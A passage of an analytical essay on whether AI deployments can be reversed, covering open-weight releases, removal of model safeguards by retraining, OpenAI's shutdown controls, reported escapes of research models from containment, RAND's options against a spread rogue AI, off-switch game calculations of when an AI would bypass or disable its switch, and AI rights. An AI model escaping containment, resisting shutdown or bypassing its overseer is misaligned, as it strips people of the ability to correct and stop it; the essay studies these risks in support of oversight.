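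The gap in hacking skills is similar or slightly wider. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, a newer version, six to seven months behind.

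These estimates depend on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability when AI improves quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

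A short gap also weakens the power to withdraw hosted models. If a government has one switched off because of what it can do, somebody may publish an equally capable model within a year, perhaps much sooner. This matters less if people object to a system's priorities rather than its capabilities. When the city stops using an AI that refuses too many families, claimants are better off even if equally capable models are available everywhere.

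### Can safeguards last after release?

Users can switch off separate screening programs, so a developer that publishes weights has to build safeguards into the model itself. These don't last well either. UK AISI says people can undo current built-in safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had retrained to remove their safeguards.

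Developers of new safeguards often report that their safeguards survive hostile retraining on thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack these safeguards, the best last only several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a safeguard that lasted thousands of steps.

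Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards later. In a study by UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it was more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile retraining, and the models lost little general ability. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it threw out many harmless documents. But a model that never learned about biological weapons can still answer questions about them if a user gives it a textbook, and filtering proved ineffective when OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss.

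Filtering seems to work for whole fields of scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies, such as being rude or refusing harmful requests. A benefits AI's priorities are probably more like those tendencies. A city that approved an open model because it treats families generously therefore could not count on other cities' copies staying generous. *Beyond the Binary* adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it for something else.

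### Could weights expire or need approved hardware?

Weights are only numbers, so they can't enforce an expiry date by themselves. A separate program or chip has to check the date, and anyone who has the plain numbers can run them on a machine that doesn't check it. Researchers have therefore tried to make weights useless without particular hardware or a secret key.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford et al., 2024) demonstrates two ways to hinder unauthorized use of a model. One makes the model work badly if someone compresses it, as people often do to run models on cheaper machines. The other ties the model to features of a particular chip, such as the number of clock cycles it needs for arithmetic. Both add very little overhead, but they are meant only to make unauthorized use inconvenient.

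A stricter design keeps the weights encrypted and gives a device the key only after the device proves that it is running approved software. The owner could then end a deployment by withholding the key. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) discuss this design for drones, medical sensors and other devices that run AI locally. They expect that an attacker with enough resources will extract something from a captured device, possibly the usable weights. Withholding the key would not disable a copy made from those weights. Researchers have also recovered key information from one hardware-locked model without reading the key directly.

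*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that hardware locking could help with safety only in niche applications. The same is true of releasing an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. In practice, current software can run such encrypted models only up to tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes locking some of a model's abilities instead of the whole model. Anyone can use the public version, and a secret key unlocks the remaining abilities by rearranging a small part of the weights. In the paper's experiments, attackers could not recover the locked abilities by retraining the public version on related data or by learning up to 90% of the key. But the largest model tested had 650 million weights, about 180 times fewer than gpt-oss-120b. The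 developer could stop giving out keys but could not take one back from someone who had saved it.

If locks did become reliable, they would also remove part of what people value in open models, which is that the developer cannot switch them off.

### Who gains a way out?

Public weights protect customers because the developer can't change or discontinue a model that people run themselves, which UK AISI counts as a benefit. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, customers with their own copies could have kept working on June 12. Public weights would also have let the people who petitioned for GPT-4o keep talking to it for as long as someone was willing to run it.

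If the supplier retired the version residents had approved, the city could likewise keep using it or hire another company to run it. Outside researchers could examine the weights instead of only sending the AI test claims. The city could also try to retrain the AI to give more priority to families in need. Suppose retraining costs 40 units no matter when the city does it, and fully corrects the AI's priorities. In the earlier example, removing the AI stopped being worthwhile after year 4, but retraining would still be worthwhile at the end of year 7, when it would prevent a loss of 60 units.

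But these powers belong to the council, not to the claimants. Suppose the supplier hears about the wrongful refusals and wants to withdraw the model everywhere. If the supplier hosts the model, it can do so even if the council objects, but if the council has the weights, it can keep using the model to keep the savings. Open weights therefore let the council stop depending on the supplier, but they also remove one way the claimants could stop being subject to the AI.

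*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, argues that open weights keep customers from being locked into a single provider. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organizations signed it, according to Lawfare. Many of them sell chips, computing or software to people who use open models, so they had a financial interest in the outcome. But the letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

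Governments want this independence too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 23 relied at least partly on an existing open model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that European countries that uncritically adopt Chinese open models would only replace one dependency with another. This is partly right, because those countries might depend on Chinese companies for the next version and would start from whatever values the developers had trained into the current one. But the companies can't switch off weights they have already published.

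### Does one more release make a difference?

Developers often defend an open release by arguing that it adds little to what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that experts should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) took the same approach while accepting that releasing weights is irreversible.

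OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss. It retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored nearly as high as the retrained version without any retraining. This is a reasonable defense of the release, because keeping gpt-oss private would have denied people a useful model and made little difference to anyone who wanted to misuse one.

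The argument is weaker as a general rule. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that is more than 5 points more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. Ten developers then publish models one after another, each 3 points more dangerous than the last. The regulator approves them all, and the final model is 30 points more dangerous than the most dangerous one public at the start. The regulator would have blocked that model if it had come first. The *International AI Safety Report* warns about this weakness.

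Irreversibility makes the problem worse because an open model stays available, so each mistaken release permanently makes the next one easier to justify. When a provider withdraws a hosted model, that dangerous alternative is gone, and the standard for later releases can become stricter again.

People may also find new uses for a model long after its release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that copying existing capabilities adds little risk, but notes that a comparison on release day does not show whether the model will cause harm later.

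Even when the marginal risk is small, that does not show that anyone has consented to it. The fiftieth person to walk across Bethany's lawn does little further damage, but he still needs her consent.

### Whose consent would an open release need?

People who download a model agree to use it, but the people they use it on may never have heard of it. If a man uses a private copy of an image model to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, she can report him, but no provider can cut off his access, even if the developer regrets releasing the model.

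A developer can permanently give away its own rights in the weights, as Sun thinks people can make irrevocable gifts. It cannot waive the rights of people whom others might harm with the model. The Apache license therefore determines what the developer may later demand from users, but not what users may do to other people.

A defender of open release could reply that publishers don't ask for the public's consent before releasing a chemistry textbook, even though they couldn't recall every copy either. We hold people responsible for what they do with a book. This argument seems right for most open models. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said his company had never advocated banning open models. Nobody has a housing claim refused just because such a model is published. The residents need a say when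 their city starts using the model, and they can still refuse then.

The reply is less convincing if a model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. The people at risk cannot protect themselves by refusing to deploy the model in their own city, because the danger comes from copies that other people run. They can object effectively only before the model is released. In this respect a release is like an amputation, except that one party decides and others bear the consequences.

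No existing body can clearly give permission on behalf of everyone at risk. A government can approve a release for its own citizens, but the weights will spread beyond its borders within minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of open models a shared international interest for this reason. Asking everyone individually would raise the same problems Wong found with explicit consent to geoengineering. A single developer can also undermine the others' restrictions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that if one company releases a model without restrictions, malicious users can choose it over equally capable models with restricted access.

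Independent testing before release could partly substitute for consent. Amodei wants it to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks it would have to include China to be effective. The US government's voluntary reviews reportedly leave out open models, an omission MacCarthy criticizes. Exempting open models is odd, because nobody can withdraw them if a review misses something.

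Developers could also release a model in stages. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises them to host a model first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a long enough period. People could then complain about the model while its developer could still switch it off. A hosted trial won't reveal what people will do once they can retrain the model in private, so testers would also need to attack its safeguards before the weights are published. If the developer decides to publish, it should say beforehand that the decision is permanent, so that people know they have only until the release to object.

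## Could people lose the power to switch an AI off?

The provider of a hosted model can normally stop it, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. People could still lose this power if an AI spreads too widely or acts to prevent its own shutdown. Even if they could still shut it down, a law or a promise protecting the AI could leave nobody entitled to do so.

### How OpenAI stops a job

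OpenAI has built a central off switch for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job that uses a model, including training runs and tests, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. Monitoring software checks what each job is doing and sends Control Room the ID of any job that should stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse the request. Stopping a job's output can take up to 35 seconds because these computers store permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh.

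If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the model produces no output for any of the jobs it covers. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits research, where a false alarm wastes only time and money. But if the city's benefits AI failed closed, families would go unpaid whenever the control system had a fault. A council might therefore prefer a switch that leaves the AI running during a fault, even though that is more dangerous if the AI caused the fault.

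OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's controls from training to public release. OpenAI had tightened them after one of its research models escaped from an isolated test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, and reaching that decision can take much longer. On September 20, a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and it took another two and a half hours for somebody to end the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In August, OpenAI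 had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff should pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the September alert had top priority, stopping the run took about five times as long as this rule allowed.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and blocked the gap at two separate layers. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer. These pauses are good evidence that a company can halt research at its own expense, but weaker evidence that it could withdraw a service people depend on, because ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running in September, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

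Monitoring an AI for trouble is also expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company under pressure to cut costs might cut monitoring first. It could then still switch the AI off quickly, but it would find out too late that it needed to.

### Many places and many owners

Control Room works because one company owns and knows about all the jobs and can refuse them at a single point. Vox observes that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, so there is no single computer to unplug. That alone does not make them hard to stop, since one company still controls access to each in every data center. OpenAI says it can already take its public services offline.

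Stopping an AI is harder when many owners have complete copies of it. Suppose 20 organizations each run a copy, and each has a 95% chance of obeying an order to stop within a day. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 organizations, it is less than 1%.

Having several owners can also make an AI easier to stop, if each controls a part that the system needs. The city's AI might need a model from one company, computers from another and payment software from a third. Any of the three could stop it. If each independently has a 95% chance of acting on a request to do so, the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%.

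Whether one surviving copy matters depends on what people are trying to stop. The residents need the AI to stop judging their claims, and a copy in another city does not prevent that. But if an AI can copy itself and attack other computers, a single surviving copy could undo the shutdown. Open weights would make this worse, because nobody would know where all the copies are.

### What could a government do about an AI that has spread?

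Vermeer (2025) examines this extreme case for RAND, an American research organization, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He then considers three responses the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, sending out electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The effect on an AI would be very uncertain. A building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the pulse's field strength to a tenth, and data centers may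 offer similar protection. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Another response is to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would severely disrupt hospitals, banks and much else.

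The last option is to release a specialized AI to hunt down the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. If this worked, it would do less damage to everyone else, but nobody knows whether it would work, and people might lose control of the specialized AI too.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that governments should plan together beforehand and put most of their effort into preventing the situation. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, and nontechnical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI. These measures might well work before an AI has spread. Governments would also have to know what they were fighting. In *Infinite Potential*, RAND describes its exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key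 need.

The nuclear option makes sense only if it would weaken the AI's ability to threaten people more than it would weaken people's ability to respond. The choice is a far more drastic version of the one the city faced in year 5, when removing its AI would have cost more than keeping it. A government that could stop an AI only by destroying its own power grid would have no practical way to switch it off.

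### Would an AI let people switch it off?

An AI might also have a reason to disable its switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a simple mathematical model of this problem, with one AI and one human. The AI is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The AI's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

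Suppose the action is worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the AI waits and the human judges perfectly, the human stops every bad action and allows every good one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human knows whether the action is good and the AI doesn't.

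Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, people gain 10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and lose 10 with probability 0.4 × e, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. Bypassing the human is worth 2, so waiting is better only when e is below 0.4. If a city official misjudged half of the AI's proposals, waiting for her would be worth only 1, and an AI trying to help the residents would do better to bypass her.

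The AI's reason to bypass the official also depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. If she wrongly stops good actions at rate s and wrongly allows bad ones at rate a, waiting is worth 6 − 6s − 4a. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as having no switch. If she catches every bad action but also stops 70% of the good ones, waiting is worth 1.8, so an overcautious official can give the AI a slightly stronger reason to bypass her than a careless one does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the AI has, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

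Even a human who never makes a mistake may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the AI and the human each know things that the other doesn't. Suppose the city's AI has a batch of claims to pay. Only the AI knows whether the batch passed its identity checks, and only the official knows whether the bank has reported a problem. All four combinations are equally likely.

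| | No bank problem | Bank problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks passed** | +10 | +4 |
| **Checks failed** | +6 | −10 |

If the AI always waits, an official who sees a bank problem will stop the payment, because its average value is then (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. Always waiting is worth 4 overall, but paying at once when the checks have passed and waiting only when they have failed is worth 5. So the AI bypasses the official half the time, even though they have the same goal and she reasons perfectly.

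In this example, the problem disappears if the AI can tell the official about the checks, because always waiting is then also worth 5. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that limited communication can make an AI wait less often. Giving officials more information usually improves the results but doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave the decision to them.

### What happens when the AI is certain?

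The incentive to wait also shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. Let p be the probability it assigns to the action being good, and suppose p is at least one half. Waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting at once is worth 20p − 10, so waiting is better only when the human's error rate, e, is below 1 − p, the AI's estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
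|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

An AI that starts out unsure of what people want and learns from experience could therefore move down this table and gradually lose its reason to let people switch it off. An AI that really knew exactly what people wanted would not need a switch, but people cannot easily tell such an AI from one that is confidently mistaken, so they still need to be able to switch it off.

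An AI has no incentive to let people switch it off if it is certain of goals that differ from ours. Suppose an AI is certain that preventing fraud matters more than helping families, and it proposes to stop payments to 500 households. This is worth +10 by the AI's standard and −10 to the residents. The official knows what the residents want, but her knowledge is no use to the AI because it isn't trying to find that out. If it acts at once, it gets 10, and if it waits and she stops it, it gets 0. If she would stop it with probability q, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − q), which is less than 10 whenever there is any chance that she would. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the switch, and that reason is stronger the more likely she is to use it.

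This risk applies only to an AI that considers its own shutdown when choosing what to do. A program that only sorts housing claims could have values very different from people's and still do nothing to protect itself. The risk is greater with AI agents, which plan their own steps toward a goal and could treat a shutdown as an obstacle.

Developers can also try to train an AI to accept shutdown for reasons other than uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to think and behave, takes this approach. It says Claude may object to legitimate human oversight, including a decision to pause it, but should not undermine that oversight through lying, sabotage or escape. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect and could give a model bad values without anyone noticing, but it does not want Claude's cooperation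 to depend on finding its reasons convincing. In terms of the game, Anthropic wants Claude to leave the switch alone even when Claude is 100% sure it is right.

It is hard to know how well such training works. In experiments published in 2026, some AI models sometimes interfered with a shutdown while they still had a task to finish. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a tendency toward self-preservation or only confusion about which instructions take priority.

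### When the switch works but nobody may use it

People could lose the legal right to stop an AI even if the off switch still worked. A council might pass a rule that makes the AI's decisions final for twenty years. A legislature might let AIs own property, which they could use to pay for their own computers and hire lawyers to fight their removal. A court might decide that an AI has a right to keep running. The council's rule would give the AI power over other people, whereas the right to keep running would protect the AI itself.

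Some legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. Utah, for example, passed a law in 2024 against granting legal personhood to AI. Companies are legal persons, which is why they can own buildings, sign contracts and sue, but they don't have all the rights of a human being.

A legislature can repeal a law, so granting a legal right is not irreversible in the way that publishing a model's weights is. But people create rights partly so that the next majority can't easily remove them. If AIs had such rights, people who wanted to withdraw their consent might first have to amend a constitution, perhaps against opposition from AIs with money to spend on the campaign.

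In its constitution, Anthropic says it expects to let AIs act on their own in more areas as people gain reason to trust them. It considers it a much bigger step to grant AIs high-stakes power that people could not take back. It thinks such decisions call for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid making them for now wherever possible. It also warns that people might grant such power unwisely or by accident.

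An accident is a serious possibility. A council would probably never vote to give an AI permanent power over housing support, but it could end up doing so by letting its caseworkers leave. The constitution's advice also fits the earlier calculation of option value, since an AI with revocable power can do useful work while people learn about its values. But the constitution is one company's document about its own models, and it does not bind a city that uses Claude. Anthropic also leaves open whether people should grant irrevocable power later.

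### Could switching off an AI wrong the AI?

Until now, the only people who could be wronged by a deployment or its end were human. A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for that being's own sake. Most people think dogs have moral status and toasters do not. Nobody knows whether any AI has or will have it. But in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, and that companies should prepare for this.

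If an AI had moral status, shutting it down might wrong it in some of the ways that killing wrongs a person. The AI could lose future experiences it would have valued, or the shutdown could cut short its plans. A council that switched off such an AI because it was slightly too slow might be doing something much worse than replacing a computer.

This would not make the residents' consent irrevocable. They gave the AI permission to judge their claims, and they can withdraw that permission without shutting the AI down. When voters remove a judge from office, she loses her power over other people but keeps her life. The city could likewise take the AI off benefits work and let it do something else. Dougherty's example of the man who runs across Bethany's lawn to escape a mob supports the same distinction. His need to survive lets him cross it without her consent, but it does not entitle him to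 manage her garden.

The distinction is less helpful if an AI is dangerous whenever it runs. People might then have to shut it down completely, much as they may use force against an innocent person who threatens their lives while sleepwalking. Money is another difficulty. If the city retired a conscious AI, it is unclear whether the city, the supplier or nobody would have a duty to pay for the computers that keep it running.

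In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Keeping the weights is cheap, and it means someone could run a retired model again. This helps if people are unsure whether an AI has moral status, because they could later correct a mistaken shutdown but could not restore a deleted model.

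However, a stored model that nobody ever runs again may be no better off than a deleted one. The promise also ends if the company shuts down. If a model is dangerous, people may have good reason to destroy every copy, because thieves could steal the stored weights. Destroying every copy would then be the safest way to withdraw the model, but also the way most likely to wrong it.

### Do bargains with AIs need promises people can't take back?

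The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a different reason for limiting people's freedom to change their minds. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that rights for AIs could protect humans, whether or not AIs have moral status. They have in mind future AIs that can pursue long-term plans and have goals people do not share. Because people might shut such an AI down, it has reason to try to prevent that, and its attempts could harm them.

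Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by holding back.

Trade could change this. If peace lets the two sides do business, and business is worth an extra 3 to each, then each gets 6 when both hold back. Attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth only 4, so neither side gains by starting a fight. But peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1 instead of 0.

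Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue over certain harms. They think a bare right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one the law gives some animals, would do little to make people safer, because it would not create these gains from trade.

Trade depends on the parties keeping their promises. Suppose people promise an AI computing time in return for designing a drug. The design is worth 10 to them and the computing time is worth 4. If they keep the promise, they gain 6. If they take the design and then switch the AI off, they gain 10. An AI that foresees this will not do the work, so people gain nothing. They would be better off if a court could force them to provide the computing time. Dougherty defends irrevocable consent in contracts for a similar reason.

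A critic can reply that trade restrains an AI only while it has more to gain from dealing with people than from defeating them. If the AI later became strong enough to gain 8 from attacking, the 6 it gets from peace and trade together would no longer stop it. People would still be bound by their promises, and they would have let the AI build up property that could help it win. This objection matters more if the economy stops needing human labor, as Kulveit and colleagues worry it could, because people would then have less to offer the AI.

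An AI has little reason to rely on promised rights that people can repeal whenever they like, but if people can't repeal them, they have given up part of their power to correct a mistake. Human contracts raise a milder form of this problem, because each party usually knows roughly what the other wants and neither can copy itself a million times.

How serious this problem is depends on what people promise. An irrevocable promise to pay for finished work carries little risk, since people know what they owe and have already received something in return. It passes Dougherty's test because the AI relies on it and people lose little by keeping it. A promise to leave an AI in charge of housing claims fails the test because families who never agreed to it could lose their homes.

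A promise never to switch off a particular AI is the hardest case. The AI might need that promise before it would feel safe enough to cooperate, but people would be giving up the power to switch it off before they knew whether its goals were compatible with theirs. A binding promise to preserve the AI's weights is less risky, because people could still stop it from acting. That promise would matter a good deal to an AI whose main concern was surviving, but very little to one that was certain of a goal it could pursue only by running now.

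## What would keeping an AI deployment revocable require?

A city could make its benefits AI permanent just by letting its caseworkers leave. David Collingridge gave advice on avoiding such mistakes in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The book also set out his dilemma that a technology is easy to control at first but hard to control by the time people know its harms.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but changing cars means changing many other things that depend on them.

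### What makes a decision easy to correct?

Collingridge thought nobody could predict the effects of a new technology well enough to escape the dilemma, so he advised people to make decisions they can easily correct. By his standard, a mistake should be quick and cheap to discover, it should do little damage, and that damage should be quick and cheap to repair. A council that judges its benefits AI by "fraud prevented" and dismisses its caseworkers fails all three requirements, because it discovers wrongful refusals late, families may lose their homes in the meantime, and going back to caseworkers is expensive.

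According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. He also advised choosing options with low fixed costs when people can't tell what correcting a mistake would cost. His cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, where long lead times, large units and specialized infrastructure made mistakes hard to correct.

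The city's real fixed costs of moving to a hosted AI come from closing the office and rewriting procedures, and the supplier's invoice doesn't include them. The AI still looks good by the criteria above, because the city builds nothing and might pay by the month.

### How can a city make sure it can stop its AI?

An automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed during a real incident in September 2026. A council should therefore test its off switch before it has to rely on it, and again after each update, because a switch can stop working without anyone damaging it.

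*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes an imaginary delivery system in which a supervisor loses the ability to close a region. Different AI agents plan routes, check them, send out vehicles, and repair communication links. The supervisor closes a region by withholding new routes for it. Over time, the checking agents learn to save routes they have verified, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. When the supervisor next closes a region, vehicles keep entering it on saved routes. The supervisor has no warning, because no agent has exceeded its permissions and deliveries have been getting faster. A gate that releases a vehicle only with a current authorization for its destination would work better, because a saved route cannot get a vehicle past it.

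Han and Boyle judge a control by the worst-case chance that the forbidden effect still occurs and by how much useful service continues. Suppose the council wants at most a 1% chance that the AI's judgment still leads to a refusal after the council has suspended the AI, while still paying at least 80% of valid claims on time.

| How the council suspends the AI | Chance that an AI refusal gets through | Valid claims paid on time |
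|---|---|---|
| Sends it no new claims | 0.5% | 85% |
| Sends it no new claims, after the payment software has begun reusing old fraud scores | 12% | 85% |
| Has a caseworker review and sign every refusal | 0.5% | 82% |
| Shuts down the whole payment system | 0% | 0% |

Sending no new claims works at first but fails once the software reuses old scores, so the council should have the signature rule working before it allows that reuse. Han and Boyle also propose a written record of each control's assumptions and the changes that should trigger a new test. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not yet tried the method on a real system.

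Starting small also helps. If the city has ten districts and starts with one, a poorly suited system harms about a tenth as many families, and the other nine still employ caseworkers who could take the claims back. This advantage disappears when the last district switches over, so a successful trial in one district doesn't show that the city could withdraw the full system.

Limits on publishing a model's weights must come before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. Developers still mostly decide this themselves. A city that fears losing a hosted model could ask for escrow, which companies already use for ordinary software. A trustee would hold a copy of the weights and hand it over only if the supplier went bankrupt or abandoned the product. This would give the city some protection against a sudden loss, and a court that wanted to stop the model would know who had copies.

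### Who may order the AI to stop?

A permission can have an end date, like the European Commission's powers to adjust details of the EU AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), these powers last for five years, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can revoke them at any time. Rules the Commission has already made stay in force after a revocation.

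However, the Commission's powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire. A city should reverse this default for its AI, so that permission to use it lapses unless the city council votes to renew it. Most city council decisions could include such a clause without new technology or national law.

The term must also be short enough to end while leaving is still worthwhile. In the earlier example where the exit cost rose by 30 units a year, leaving stopped being worthwhile after year 4, so a five-year permission would end too late. A three-year permission would come up for renewal while leaving was still worth 50 units. The supplier's contract should end on the same date as the permission, or the city might have to keep paying for an AI it no longer permits.

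The AI Act also lets regulators remove AI systems, but it uses "withdrawal" in a narrower sense. *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawing a system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling it as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Residents who wanted to end a deployment would therefore need a recall.

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that finds an AI system in breach of the EU AI Act must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does too little, the authority itself must restrict or remove the system. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does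 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the most extreme measure available to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

These powers are new; the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, the AI Office can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to make an ordered correction.

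Most of this might not apply to a European city's benefits AI for several years. The Act classifies AI that decides eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the main duties for such systems until December 2, 2027. If the city deploys its AI before then and doesn't significantly change the design, the city and its supplier have until August 2, 2030 to comply. Until then, an authority could still act against practices the Act already prohibits, but it could hardly order a recall over duties that don't yet apply.

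A recall under Article 79 also requires a breach of the Act, so it does not cover a lawful AI that residents no longer want. To remove one, residents need something like the expiring permission.

Researchers have proposed more specialized tools. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would give each approved deployment a digital certificate with an expiry date, which a regulator could suspend or revoke after a serious incident. Insurers and purchasers could check the certificate automatically. To earn it, a deployment would need to reach a minimum score on each of five measures, including one for how reliably people can override it or shut it down. (The rule as written requires a high score for risk too, so the risk scale presumably runs from dangerous to safe.)

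*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that no responsible director or public official could give an AI agent legal authority without some way to limit and revoke it, given how much harm the agent could do without human review. The paper proposes registering each agent under a person or organization that answers for it, and having software check that the agent stays within its legal limits as it acts. In the city, revoking the AI's authority would presumably make its later refusals legally void, even if the software kept issuing them.

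Neither proposal is law, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. Revoking a certificate would also not bring back the caseworkers.

### How can a city afford to stop?

The simplest way to keep caseworkers in practice is to give them real work. If they decided a randomly chosen tenth of all claims, they would keep their skills and could train recruits, and the old software would have to keep working. The Norwegian doctors who worked about as well after losing their AI give some reason for optimism, but we can't tell from their trial how little practice is enough.

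A second supplier is useful if the first one fails or raises its prices. Approving replacements in advance might have shortened the seven months the Pentagon needed to stop relying on Claude. But switching to another supplier's AI doesn't help residents who want a person to decide their claims.

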